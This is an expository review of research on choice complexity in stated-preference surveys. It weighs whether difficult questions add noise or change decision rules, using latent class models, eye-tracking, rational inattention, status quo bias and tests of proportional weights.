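| 1.0 | 8 | 55% | 16% | 29% |
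| 1.0 | 15 | 37% | 17% | 46% |

At the start of the survey, the compensatory state becomes more likely as entropy rises to about 0.6, then less likely as entropy rises further. This resembles the inverted U that Keller and Staelin proposed. But cumulative entropy reached about 8 after eight questions, so the average question had an entropy of about 1. The reversal near 0.6 therefore probably depends on a minority of easy questions.

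These percentages assume that a high value of the selection factor leads to state 1. Swait and Adamowicz's discussion of their results requires this assumption, but their printed formulas, given above, imply the opposite. If the formulas and coefficients are correct as printed, people become more compensatory as entropy rises above 0.6. A sign error in the formulas seems more likely than a mistake throughout the discussion, but the direction of the main result depends on which is wrong.

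Swait and Adamowicz expected tired respondents to simplify, and the first half of the survey fits this. In a question with an entropy of 1, the probability of state 1 rises from 39% at the start to 55% at the midpoint. Their graph ends there, but the fitted curve peaks at a cumulative entropy of about 7 and then turns down. If entropy kept accumulating at the same pace, it would reach about 15 by the last question, and respondents would be slightly more compensatory than at the start, which fatigue alone can't explain.

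### Are the states decision rules?

The labels depend partly on which coefficients were statistically significant. At the 90% level that Swait and Adamowicz used in their graphs, 16 of the 20 coefficients are significant in state 1, compared with 14 in the supposedly compensatory state. Price has a significant effect for three of the four brands in state 1. Shoppers in that state were therefore not ignoring everything except sweetness and brand, so the argument that they used a simplified rule depends on how large those two effects are.

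State 2 is harder to interpret. Its weight on sweetness for the Old South brand is −11.0, but the t-statistic rounds to zero, so the standard error must be over 200. The other Old South coefficients are similarly imprecise. Estimates this imprecise are compatible with no effect or an enormous one, so they don't establish Swait and Adamowicz's interpretation that people in state 2 didn't use the information about that brand. The state covers only about one answer in six, which may not be enough to estimate 20 coefficients.

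States 1 and 3 also differ in ways that simplification doesn't easily explain. People in state 1 strongly dislike sweetened juice from Old South and the generic brand, while people in state 3 significantly prefer it. A shortcut might lead a shopper to ignore sweetness or give it too much weight, but it is hard to see why a shortcut would turn a preference into an aversion. It seems more likely that some shoppers like sweet juice and others don't. A difference in scale can't reverse the sign of a weight, but it may explain some of the other differences, since the model uses the same noise level for every state.

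The states' probabilities could depend on entropy even if nobody switches rules. All the shoppers answered questions of similar difficulty, so the dependence shouldn't come from some groups getting harder questions, but entropy also depends on which juices a question offers. If tastes are more varied than three sets of weights can represent, letting the mix of states change with entropy may therefore improve the fit. The number of options may also explain the result. With three options, entropy can't exceed 1.10, so the highest values occurred only when people could also buy nothing, and that option may have affected their choices for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

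Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that they didn't model transitions between states. A rise in state 1 from 39% to 55% could mean that 16% of people switched to it, or that many more switched in both directions. They say their results suggest switching but don't directly support it. The journal version, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice* (Swait and Adamowicz, 2001), is also more cautiously worded, describing "changing aggregate preferences" within a "maintained compensatory framework".

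Later latent class models face similar problems. Many include a class that gives an attribute zero weight, to represent people who ignore it. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2012), Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues warn that such models can fail to distinguish ignoring an attribute from differences in taste. For example, a model may place a commuter who cares only slightly about comfort in the class that ignores it.

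An alternative is to write the shortcuts into the model. *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs* (Leamer and Lustig, 2017) does this for 11,459 people who answered questions about paying to protect endangered marine species. For example, one class of respondents always rejected any new protection, while another considered only the environmental improvements. With five such rules in the model, only 23.4% of respondents seemed to weigh costs against benefits. But this share changed considerably when Leamer and Lustig changed the list of rules, and they call the variability "troubling". A rule can fit well even if people don't use it, when the model leaves out the rule they do use.

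### Measuring what people ignore

Other researchers have looked for a more direct link between difficulty and attribute non-attendance, or ignoring one or more attributes. According to Lew and Whitehead's *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, DeShazo and Fermo argued in 2004 that people divide their attention by weighing the effort it takes against its benefits, and that a model in which complexity changes only the noise may overestimate that noise. DeShazo and Fermo varied the numbers of options and attributes in their surveys and found strong evidence that people often used only part of the information. In 2006, Hensher asked respondents which attributes they had ignored, and they reported ignoring more when the survey was more complex. Such reports may be inaccurate. For example, someone who says she ignored the fare may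 have given it a little weight.

Researchers can use eye-tracking to study decision rules without asking people how they chose. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, recorded where 32 people in Melbourne looked while they chose between a conventional and a complementary medicine. Each person answered eight questions, which described the medicines by three to eight attributes. Half of the participants started with the simplest question and half with the most complex.

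In the two questions with three attributes, an average of 94% of participants looked at every attribute for at least one of the medicines. With eight attributes, only about half did. If the chance of missing each attribute had stayed the same and the misses were independent, having more attributes to miss would have lowered the share only to about 85%. People therefore became more likely to miss any given attribute.

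The effect was modest in absolute terms. Spinks and Mortimer's regression implies that going from three attributes to eight led people to miss about one more attribute, and that the increase had almost levelled off by the eighth. The order of the questions made no significant difference, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the result. But the longer questions also introduced realistic product labels, so the layout changed along with the number of attributes.

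Only 10 of the 32 participants missed the same number of attributes throughout the survey, which fits poorly with models that assign each person one fixed pattern of attention. In this respect, Swait and Adamowicz were right to let the state change from question to question.

People can also look at an attribute without using it to choose. According to *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, they can look at it without noticing it. Or a commuter may read the fares, decide that they are all affordable, and choose on time alone, in which case eye-tracking would miss the change of rule. But if she never looks at the fares and doesn't already know them, they can't affect her choice. An attribute that nobody looks at is therefore better evidence of a changed rule than an insignificant coefficient.

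Larger studies mostly find that people ignore more information when they are given more of it. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018) reports two eye-tracking experiments with 109 and 117 participants, who ignored significantly more attributes when there were more options and also ignored entire options. Shen, Gao and Schroeder, in *Attribute Non-Attendance In Food Choice Experiments Under Varying Information Load*, used latent classes and found that people used simple rules more as the amount of information grew. In three experiments, Elgayar and Yegoryan (2025), in *Information Processing Patterns during Choice*, found that people ignored more when there were more attributes. The number of options had a non-linear effect, which Elgayar and Yegoryan interpret as extra effort at moderate complexity and overload beyond that. Attention to price fell less than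 attention to other attributes.

Swait and Adamowicz report that participants in an older eye-tracking study by Russo and Dosher took shortcuts when choosing between two options. They ignored minor attributes or counted the attributes on which each option was better, and apparently did so regardless of how difficult the decision was, so some shortcuts may be habits.

Most of this evidence concerns the amount of information. The similarity in utility of the best options is less well studied, but *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* included it in its measure of complexity, along with the number of options and the number of attributes. The study found that complexity and individual decision time affected people's decision strategies and systematic utilities as well as the error.

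Theories disagree about what people should do when options are close. Cameron and DeShazo (2008), in *Differential Attention to Attributes in Utility-theoretic Choice Models*, argue that the benefit of considering one more attribute depends on how much utility a person can expect to lose by ignoring it, which implies that people should consider more attributes when options are close. If two buses are nearly equal on fare and time, comfort could easily decide which is better, so it is worth checking, but comfort is unlikely to matter if one bus is far ahead. In a survey about reducing health risks, they found that attention depended on the mix of attribute levels in the choice set.

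Ghaderi (2026), in *Attention-Entropy Random Utility*, instead assumes that people dislike being unsure and favour whichever attributes make one option stand out. In his model, the probability of considering only the subset $J$ of the attributes is proportional to

$$e^{-\alpha H(J)}$$

where $H(J)$ is the entropy of the choice when the person considers only those attributes, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly she avoids uncertainty. Her taste weights never change.

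For buses A and B without the seats, entropy is 0.685 when the commuter considers both fare and time, 0.582 for fare alone and 0.627 for time alone. Either attribute alone therefore makes the choice clearer than both together. If $\alpha$ is 10, she considers both only 18% of the time, compared with a third if $\alpha$ is zero. When she chooses between A and D, which differ only in fare, she considers both attributes 34% of the time, because leaving one out doesn't make the choice any clearer. In this model, trade-offs lead people to ignore attributes even when there are only two to read. Ghaderi tested how well the model predicts choices, but he didn't observe which attributes people considered.

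## Limited attention and the pull of default options

A commuter's mistakes can favour one option even if she uses no shortcut. Suppose she has taken bus A for years when a new bus, B, starts on the same route. Working out from the timetable whether B would suit her better takes effort, and if it takes too much, she will stay with A. She is then relying on what she believed before she opened the timetable; her tastes haven't changed, and she hasn't decided to ignore any attribute. Most of her mistakes will be staying with A when B is better, whereas errors on the noise-only account favour no option in particular.

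### Paying for information

Economists describe this with a theory called rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in macroeconomics. A person starts with some beliefs about the options, chooses what to find out and how thoroughly, and pays for information in proportion to the entropy it removes from her beliefs:

$$\text{cost} = \lambda \big( H(\text{beliefs before}) - E[H(\text{beliefs after})] \big)$$

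Here $\lambda$ is the cost of a unit of information. One justification for this measure is that if she asked a series of yes-or-no questions, each at the same cost, the number she could expect to need would be proportional to the entropy removed.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, work out how such a person chooses if she spends her attention as well as possible. When the true utilities are $V_1, \dots, V_J$, she picks option $i$ with probability

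$$P_i = \frac{P_i^0 \, e^{V_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0 \, e^{V_j/\lambda}}$$

where $P_i^0$ is how often she would choose that option on average, over all the situations she thinks possible. This is a logit with a scale of $1/\lambda$ in which each option also has a weight. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary logit. Dearer information then has exactly the same effect as a higher error variance. The noise-only account is therefore a special case of this model, in which the person has no reason to favour any option before she looks.

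The weights depend on $\lambda$ too. For every option she ever chooses, the ratio $e^{V_i/\lambda} / \sum_j P_j^0 e^{V_j/\lambda}$ must average 1 over the possible situations. Suppose bus A has a utility of 0 for certain, while B has a utility of 1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, so A looks better beforehand. Solving the condition gives

$$P_B^0 = \frac{0.4\,e^{1/\lambda} - 0.6}{e^{1/\lambda} - 1}$$

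as long as $\lambda$ is below about 2.47. Above that, she never takes B.

| Price of information $\lambda$ | B's average share | B's share when B is better | B's share when A is better | Entropy removed from beliefs | Entropy of the choice when B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 97% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 81% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 28% | 52% | 13% | 0.09 | 0.69 |
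| 2 | 9% | 14% | 6% | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When B is better, its share here is 52% at a price of 1 and 14% at a price of 2. An ordinary logit with the same scale would give it 73% and 62%, and no amount of noise would push its share below half.

A researcher who added a constant for bus A to an ordinary logit would interpret the pull toward A as a preference for it. With the usual fare weight of −0.5, the constant would be worth 54 cents when the difficulty of acquiring information is set at 0.5, $1.85 at 1 and $9.17 at 2, even though the commuter's tastes don't change.

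The last two columns contain different kinds of entropy. Rational inattention uses the entropy of a person's beliefs about the options, while Swait and Adamowicz's complexity measure is the entropy of the person's predicted choice. As the price of information rises, the commuter learns less, but the entropy of her choice rises and then falls back to zero. At a price of 2.5 she always takes A, so the question looks perfectly easy by Swait and Adamowicz's measure, even though her beliefs still have their initial entropy of 0.673.

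Stakes matter in this model, unlike in Shubatt and Yang's ratio. Doubling every utility has the same effect as halving the penalty on information, so people look more carefully when they have more to lose. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on using entropy to measure this penalty.

### Predictions for surveys

Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Choice in Marketing through the Lens of Rational Inattention*, apply the theory to choice experiments. They divide attributes into simple ones, which people take in without effort, and complex ones, which require effort. Their main example is a car with a visible list price and a discount that is hard to check.

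Suppose the car is worth 2 to a buyer, and the discount is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. At a list price of 3, she gains 1 by buying if the discount applies and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the discount is worth checking. At a price of 2.25, the discount still determines whether she should buy, but buying without checking risks a loss of only 0.25, so with $\lambda$ at 0.5 she doesn't check. The effect of the discount on choices is therefore largest when the visible attributes leave the options close to a tie, and it disappears at very high or low prices.

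Widening the range of discounts makes the discount more worth checking, so each extra dollar of discount should affect choices more. The predicted effect on consistency is U-shaped. With a narrow range, people ignore the discount and choose consistently on price. With a moderate range, they check it at some prices and not at others, which looks like noise in an ordinary logit. With a very wide range, they nearly always check it, and their choices become consistent again.

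Dellaert and colleagues found that larger price differences make choices less consistent, which could be the first half of this U. This is weak support, because a U-shaped curve can produce either a rise or a fall, depending on where a study's range lies. A survey would have to cover a range wide enough to show the turning point.

To test the effect of set size, Turlo and colleagues simulated choices between one car and no car, then added a second car. A dollar of price and a dollar of discount had the same true value. In an ordinary logit, the magnitude of the price coefficient fell from 11.4 to 9.1 and that of the discount coefficient from 4.3 to 4.0. Their measure of consistency, a standard fit statistic, dropped from 0.69 to 0.38. The larger set thus appeared to add noise and change the relative weights of price and discount, although tastes had not changed. In the yogurt experiment,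 by contrast, larger sets made choices more consistent.

Turlo and colleagues tested their model only on simulated data. They generated 20 choices for each of 1,000 artificial buyers, and their model recovered the true weights, while an ordinary logit made price seem 2.28 times as important as the discount. This shows that the method can work if people behave as the theory assumes. Turlo and colleagues cite laboratory studies as evidence that people do, including one by Dean and Neligh in which participants had to judge the proportions of red and blue balls before choosing an action. Participants adjusted their attention to the rewards, and adding an action could make them more likely to choose one that was already available. But the experimenters had told them the odds and the payoffs, whereas someone answering a survey about cars has to judge for herself which discounts are likely.

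### Looking one step ahead

Working out how best to allocate attention can be harder than the choice itself. Yang, Toubia and de Jong (2015), in *A Bounded Rationality Model of Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, assume that people plan much less than this would require. They tracked respondents' eye movements during choices among four laptops described by six attributes, a table of 24 cells. One respondent in 100 would win €800 towards a laptop, based on that person's answers.

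In the model, a person decides after each glance whether to look at another cell or to stop and choose. She judges the next glance as if she would have to choose immediately after it. Planning the whole search instead would require her to keep track of $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, combinations of cells already seen, while making about ten glances a second.

Her memory is also imperfect. If an attribute has $L$ possible levels, the probability she assigns to the true one after $n$ glances is

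$$w = \frac{e^{\eta n}}{L - 1 + e^{\eta n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the information she takes in per glance. With four levels and an $\eta$ of 1, this probability rises from 25% before she looks to 48% after one glance, 71% after two and 87% after three. Yang and colleagues included this feature because people went back to 62% of the cells they had looked at.

Looking only one step ahead can also bias errors towards the option that is ahead when the search stops. Suppose bus A is ahead by 0.5 units of utility, and two unread attributes could each favour bus B by up to 0.3. Neither attribute alone could put B ahead, so a commuter who considers reading only one more attribute sees no benefit in it and takes A, even though the two together could have reversed her choice.

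Yang and colleagues report that their model predicts new choices better, distinguishes better between attributes and allows shorter questionnaires. These results show that eye movements contain useful information about preferences. They don't establish that harder questions make people stop too soon, which would require comparing questions of different difficulty.

### Keeping things as they are

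Many surveys let people keep the current situation, called the status quo, or choose none of the options. Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009), in *Complexity in choice experiments*, list several reasons people choose the status quo. People may prefer it, perhaps for features the survey leaves out. They may also want to avoid a difficult trade-off, or feel less responsible for a bad outcome if they did nothing to cause it. Lanz and Provins (2015), in *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services*, similarly warn that people who often choose the status quo may be unwilling to evaluate the trade-offs at all.

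Rational inattention predicts a pull towards the status quo only when people expect it to be the better option, and a pull away from it when they expect a change to be an improvement. If B in the earlier example were equally likely to be better or worse than A, each bus would get half the choices on average at any price of information, even though the commuter knows A's utility exactly. Familiarity alone therefore gives A no advantage in this example.

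Experiments in psychology and marketing found that people avoid choosing when options are hard to tell apart. Boxall and colleagues cite Tversky and Shafir (1992), who showed that adding a similar alternative made people more likely to put off the choice or stay with the status quo. Golek's doctoral thesis, *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments* (2005), summarises related work by the marketing researcher Ravi Dhar, who found in 1997 that people deferred more often when the options were close in attractiveness. Adding an equally attractive option increased deferral, while adding an inferior one reduced it.

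In a logit with a constant scale, any added option takes some share from "none". Suppose a bus is better than staying at home by 1 unit of utility and the scale is 2, so 12% of people stay at home. Adding a second, equally good bus would cut that to 6%. But if comparing the buses lowered the scale to 0.5, making choices noisier, 23% would stay at home. Extra noise can therefore explain some increase in the share choosing "none". In this example it could not raise that share above a third, which is the share each of the three options would get if people guessed.

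Boxall and colleagues looked for the same tendency in two Canadian surveys, one of 519 people about protecting caribou in Alberta and one of 192 people about managing forests in Saskatchewan. Each question offered the status quo and two alternatives. The researchers measured complexity by counting the attributes on which one option differed from the other two, the attributes on which all three differed, and the questions a person had already faced. People chose the status quo more often as complexity increased, and age and education also affected this choice. In a preliminary check, the attribute weights didn't seem to change with complexity. The researchers left the effect on error variance for later work.

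More differences between options also mean more departures from the current situation. Boxall and colleagues note that earlier experiments suggest people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If so, each additional change could make the status quo more appealing without making the question harder. The effect of question order doesn't have this problem, but it could reflect boredom.

A larger Australian study varied the number of options at random. Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, asked 1,827 people about restoring a wetland. Each person answered eight questions with one, two or three alternatives to the status quo.

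| Alternatives to the status quo | Status quo chosen | Share if everyone guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |

Adding a second alternative made people less likely to keep the status quo, perhaps because they were more likely to find something they wanted. Adding a third reversed part of that fall. Noise that favours no option probably doesn't explain the reversal, because it would tend to pull the status quo's share towards 25%. But people's reports of difficulty don't match the pattern well, since 12% found it hard to pick an option with one alternative, 17% with two and 16% with three. Strategy could also matter when people vote on a public project, since someone who expects her favourite to lose may support her second choice.

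Weng and colleagues found, as Boxall and colleagues had, that people chose the status quo more often in later questions. They also cite a 2011 study by Adamowicz and others that found the opposite. Willingness to pay for the restored wetland didn't differ significantly between the three versions.

Golek compared how well different complexity measures predicted choices of "none" in 11 data sets from the company Sawtooth Software, each with between 50 and 1,202 participants. On average, people chose "none" in 22% of their answers. In one data set, about 11% of participants rejected every product they saw and about 13% never chose "none", which means that much of the variation in that data set was between people rather than between questions.

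She tested one measure at a time and let the tendency to choose "none" vary from person to person. The table counts the data sets in which the effect was significant at the 5% level. A positive coefficient is taken to mean more "none" answers, as she does for these measures.

| Measure | More "none" answers | Fewer "none" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 3 |
| Number of trade-offs | 0 | 2 |
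| Size of trade-offs | 2 | 1 |
| Average spread of levels within options | 3 | 5 |
| Differences between options in that spread | 4 | 1 |
| Average spread of levels across options | 4 | 1 |
| Differences between attributes in that spread | 2 | 0 |

In Golek's regressions, an increase of one unit in entropy multiplied the odds of choosing "none" by 2.5 in one data set but reduced them in three others, where the multipliers were 0.17 to 0.40. Those reductions conflict with Dhar's finding that close options lead to more deferral. The spread across options was a more consistent predictor. In the four data sets where it increased "none" answers, a rise of 0.1 in the average standard deviation raised the odds by 3% to 15%. The regressions didn't control for how attractive the products were, though, and people have a good reason to choose "none" when every product is poor.

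Even the direction of these effects is uncertain. Golek's significant coefficients for questions early in the survey are all positive. She interprets these as fewer "none" answers, but interprets positive coefficients for the other measures as more. If positive coefficients meant fewer "none" answers for every measure, entropy would increase "none" answers in three of the four data sets, as Dhar's work suggests, and the spread across options would reduce them in four out of five.

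## Tests that separate added noise from a changed rule

Extra noise, a shortcut and a habit of taking the old bus can all lower the share of commuters who pick the better bus. To tell noise from a changed rule, a researcher has to look at all the taste weights together. If a harder question only adds noise, it multiplies every weight by the same factor. The weights from hard questions, plotted against those from easy ones, then lie on a straight line through the origin, apart from sampling error, and the slope is the ratio of the two scales. If the rule changes, some weights shrink more than others, or grow, and the points no longer fall on one line through the origin.

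Suppose half the commuters in a survey see travel times in minutes and the other half have to work them out from a timetable. Everyone answers two questions. In the first, the cheaper bus saves $4 and takes 20 minutes longer. In the second, it saves $2 and takes 40 minutes longer. With the usual weights of −0.5 per dollar and −0.05 per minute, the cheaper bus is ahead by 1 unit of utility in the first question and behind by 1 in the second.

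| Share choosing the cheaper bus | Minutes | Timetable, scale halved | Timetable, time weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves $4, takes 20 minutes longer | 73% | 62% | 82% |
| Saves $2, takes 40 minutes longer | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Value of a minute | 10 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |

Noise pulls both shares towards one half, whereas both shares rise if commuters give time less weight. The earlier comparisons of willingness to pay between survey designs were an informal version of this test, since willingness to pay is a ratio of weights.

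### Swait and Louviere's two steps

Swait and Louviere gave the formal version in 1993. The researcher first fits a separate logit to each group, with $K$ weights in each, and adds up the two log likelihoods, $L_1 + L_2$. She then fits one set of weights to both groups but lets the second group have its own scale, which gives a log likelihood of $L_\mu$. A simple way to do this is to multiply all the attributes in the second group's data by a trial number, fit an ordinary logit to the pooled data, and keep the number that fits best. If the weights really are proportional, the statistic

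$$-2\,[L_\mu - (L_1 + L_2)]$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom in large samples, because the separate models have $2K$ parameters and the joint one has $K+1$. A large value rejects the noise-only account, and the test stops there. Otherwise she goes on to fit a model with the same weights and the same scale for everyone, and a second statistic, $-2\,[L_p - L_\mu]$ with one degree of freedom, shows whether the noise differed.

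With 100 commuters in each group and the shares in the table, halving the scale gives a statistic of 0 in the first step and 5.5 in the second. The 5% threshold is 3.84 for both, so she would conclude that the timetable added noise. Halving the time weight gives 13.6 in the first step, so she would reject proportional weights. If she had skipped the first step in that case, the best-fitting ratio of scales would have been almost exactly 1, and she would have concluded that the timetable made no difference.

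Passing the first step does not rule out a changed decision rule. Suppose the timetable makes half the commuters ignore time and the other half ignore the fare, while each keeps the usual weight on the attribute they still consider. The cheaper bus then gets 57% in the first question and 43% in the second. The shares would be the same if everyone's scale had fallen to 0.3, so the statistic is zero, although nobody weighs money against time any longer. Nearly random answers also pass, because any set of weights predicts nearly random choices when the scale is close to zero.

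The test can also reject the noise-only account when it is true. In the earlier example where most commuters slightly preferred bus A and the rest strongly preferred B, halving everyone's scale moved A's share from 44% to 39%. A logit with one set of tastes would therefore estimate that the average preference for B had nearly doubled, when it should have halved. Differences between the questions can also cause a false rejection. If the hard questions happen to involve higher fares, and a dollar matters less at $12 than at $2, the fare weight will fall relative to the others without any change in how people decide.

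Under rational inattention, making information harder to acquire shrinks all the attribute weights by the same factor but can increase the constant for an option that people expected to be better, such as a familiar one. A test that requires the constants to change by the same factor will then reject proportionality, while a test that lets them differ freely between groups may not. It seems best to report both tests and the size of the change in each ratio, because with a large enough sample even a trivial change will lead to rejection.

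### Letting difficulty change the scale and the weights

When difficulty comes in degrees, a researcher can put it in both places at once:

$$P_{it} = \frac{e^{\mu_t V_{it}}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_t V_{jt}}}, \qquad \mu_t = e^{\theta C_t}, \qquad V_{it} = \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k C_t)\,x_{itk}$$

Here $\theta$ measures the effect of complexity on noise, and each $\gamma_k$ measures its effect on one weight. The noise-only model sets every $\gamma_k$ to zero, which makes it nested in the larger model, so a researcher can compare their log likelihoods.

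If $C$ takes only two values, easy and hard, the larger model has $K+1$ parameters to describe changes in only $K$ weights. The analyst has to set one of the $\gamma_k$ to zero, and the choice is arbitrary. For example, the commuters' fare weight stayed at −0.5 while their time weight went from −0.05 to −0.025. If she holds the fare weight fixed, she finds that the noise stayed the same and the time weight halved. If she holds the time weight fixed, she finds that the scale halved and the fare weight doubled. Both versions fit equally well, so she can use the data to reject the noise-only account but not to measure how much noise the timetable added.

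With many levels of complexity, the model can separate $\theta$ from the $\gamma_k$, but only by assuming the shapes of the curves. If the noise rises and then falls, as in several of Swait and Adamowicz's data sets, a scale of $e^{\theta C}$ can't fit this pattern. The $\gamma_k$ will absorb some of the misfit, and the test may reject the noise-only account even though the ratios between coefficients haven't changed. To check for this, a researcher can see whether the estimated $\gamma_k$ are all in the same proportion to the $\beta_k$. If they are, a more flexible scale function should be able to replace them.

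### A model with all the channels open

Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest (2012), in *Complexity effects in choice experiment-based models*, considered three sources of difficulty: the number of options, the number of attributes, and how close the most attractive options were in utility. They also used the time each person took to decide. They were interested in these effects because firms use choice experiments to forecast sales, and a shop shelf may be more or less complex than the survey.

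They therefore tested how well models predict choices within one level of complexity and across levels. Prediction across levels is the harder test. If difficulty only added noise, a firm could take the weights from a simple survey, adjust the scale, and correctly predict market shares in a complex one. In the bus example, a forecast based on the survey with minutes gives a 73% share to the bus that saves $4. Among passengers who face the timetable, the correct share is 62% on one account and 82% on the other, so adjusting only the scale could move the forecast in the wrong direction.

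Dellaert and colleagues introduced the complexity-adjusted mixed logit (CAM logit) to capture the effects of complexity and decision time on people's decision strategies and systematic utilities as well as on the error. They used it to show how predicted market shares differ between levels of complexity. Dellaert and van Soest's earlier yogurt experiment with Conlon used a model that let only the scale differ between choice sets, so it could not detect a change of strategy.

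These tests provide some of the most direct evidence that both accounts, added noise and a changed decision rule, are partly right, but the strength of the evidence varies with the source of difficulty. Experimenters can assign the numbers of options and attributes, but they can't assign closeness in utility without knowing people's tastes, and they don't assign decision time in ordinary surveys.

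Varying the number of attributes can change the ratio of weights even if the decision rule stays the same. If a short survey leaves out comfort, a commuter may assume that the $4 bus has better seats and mind the fare less. Once a longer survey describes the seats, she no longer infers comfort from the fare, so her fare weight grows.

### Asking people how hard it was

In the health-risk survey mentioned earlier, the economist Trudy Ann Cameron and her colleagues asked American adults to choose one of two programmes that would reduce their risk of particular illnesses, or neither. People then rated the difficulty of each choice from 1 (easy) to 7 (very difficult). Duquette (2010), in *Choice Difficulty and Risk Perceptions in Environmental Economics*, analysed 8,807 choices by 1,789 people. The average rating was 2.88, so most people didn't find the questions very hard, and ratings fell as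 the survey went on.

Entropy helped to predict the ratings, even when Duquette compared only answers from the same person. A simpler measure, the standard deviation of the options' estimated utilities, worked about equally well. As the spread within options increased, with good levels on some attributes and bad levels on others, the ratings first rose and then fell, although one might have expected a steady rise.

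Difficulty also depended on the respondent. Women, people with less education and people with higher incomes found the choices harder, while older people found them easier. A "hard question" in a test of proportional weights is therefore hard for some respondents and easy for others, and the estimated change in weights averages over both groups.

Difficulty ratings may not reveal shortcuts, because people give them after choosing and a shortcut makes choosing easy. A commuter who gives up on the timetable and takes the cheapest bus may well give the question a rating of 1 ("easy"). If difficulty drives people to shortcuts, some of the resulting choices will be among the questions rated easy, and comparing weights between low and high ratings could mislead. Duquette found that respondents who turned down the programmes every time gave lower ratings, which he took as a sign of inattention.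 About 40% of the "easy" ratings came from people who gave that rating to all their choices, and some of them may simply have clicked the first box.

Duquette, Cameron and DeShazo (2009), in *Subjective Choice Difficulty as a Context Effect in Stated Preference Surveys*, linked the ratings to the choices by estimating a heteroscedastic logit in which the error variance depended on rated difficulty. In his thesis, Duquette describes a larger joint model, in which difficulty could shift the weights, the scale or both, as a "rather daunting task" still in progress. The joint model is the one that would bear on the question here, but the university's page for *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* lists the project as suspended.

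### Mental load

Researchers can also make choosing harder by giving people something else to think about as they decide. This removes many of the confounds above, because the options, attributes and wording stay the same.

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, imposed cognitive load with the n-back task, in which a person follows a series of items and says whether each one matches the item $n$ places earlier. Their three experiments covered risky choices, choices between earlier and later payments, and strategic games. The load varied within each participant, so differences in taste between people could not produce the effect. They fitted a model that allowed load to change either a person's preference or her consistency. In all three areas, load mainly reduced consistency, both for individuals and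 for the group.

Their result helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether load makes people more cautious or less. Suppose a person without load chooses a safe payment over a gamble 80% of the time in one question and 20% of the time in another with a more generous gamble. If load only adds noise, halving her scale, these figures become 67% and 33%. She seems bolder in the first question and more cautious in the second. A real increase in caution would raise both figures, so an experiment needs both kinds of question to distinguish it from noise.

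The same confusion can arise when comparing people. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, reports that most risk-taking tasks tend to make random choices look like risk seeking. If a task has ten questions and a risk-neutral person would take the gamble in three of them, someone who answers at random will take it in five on average. On such a task, people who make more errors will appear to like risk more.

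These results are good evidence that cognitive load doesn't change people's preferences. They are weaker evidence that it leaves decision rules unchanged, because a preference parameter describes how much someone minds risk or delay, and a shortcut need not change it in any consistent direction. If some people under load look only at the prizes and others only at the probabilities, the group may only look noisier, like the commuters who split between ignoring time and ignoring the fare. Fitting the model to individuals helps only if each person sticks to one shortcut. A choice between two gambles also gives people little information to ignore, compared with a survey question that has six options and fifteen attributes.

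### Investment menus with a best answer

*Choice Set Complexity* (Scholl, 2022), a study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, used choices with a right answer, as the phone-plan experiment did. Participants divided an imaginary $10,000 among five index funds and were told they would be paid more if their investments performed better. All the funds tracked the S&P 500 share index, so the best decision was to put everything into the one with the lowest fee. The menu also listed each fund's return since it began, which looks like a measure of quality but depends almost entirely on when the fund started.

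Scholl drew the five funds from a pool of twelve, which gives 792 possible menus. He measured complexity by the correlation between fees and listed returns within a menu. At −1, the cheapest fund also has the highest listed return, so there is no apparent trade-off. At +1, the highest listed returns come with the highest fees.

Randomisation partly failed in the first round, which had 4,021 people. The software assigned only 284 of the menus, and people who got easy menus differed from those who got hard ones in education and other respects. Scholl repeated the experiment about eight months later with proper randomisation and 2,890 people, 1,834 of whom had taken part before. The results were largely the same, including in within-person comparisons.

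He measured the quality of a decision by where the fees fell between the lowest and the highest possible on that menu:

$$\frac{\text{fees paid} - \text{lowest possible fees}}{\text{highest possible fees} - \text{lowest possible fees}}$$

Going from the least to the most complex menus raised this figure by 16 to 20 percentage points. In the first round, only about 13% of people put everything into the cheapest fund, and about as many split their money equally among all five funds. Strategies were highly unstable between rounds, and few of the people who found the best answer in the first round repeated it.

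The rise in fees could occur without either noise or a change of rule, so it is weaker evidence against the noise-only account than it looks. Someone who always buys the fund with the highest listed return pays the lowest fee on the menu at a correlation of −1 and the highest at +1. If one person in five did this and nobody else reacted to complexity, average fees would rise by 20 points. These buyers use the same poor rule on every menu, but on the easy menus it happens to lead them to the right fund.

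Scholl reports some evidence that more sophisticated investors chase returns or low fees depending on the menu, which would be a real change of rule. This is hard to establish from these choices because both strategies pick the same fund on the easiest menus. To identify the kind of mistakes people make, a researcher needs menus where different rules pick different funds and where something else, such as a more confusing layout, makes some menus harder than others.

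### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the models allow different things to change. Swait and Adamowicz found an effect on noise when they held the weights fixed, and they found different sets of weights in the orange juice study, where they held the noise fixed. Neither result is evidence against the other account. The findings of Olschewski and colleagues and of Dellaert and colleagues are stronger evidence because their models could have supported either account.

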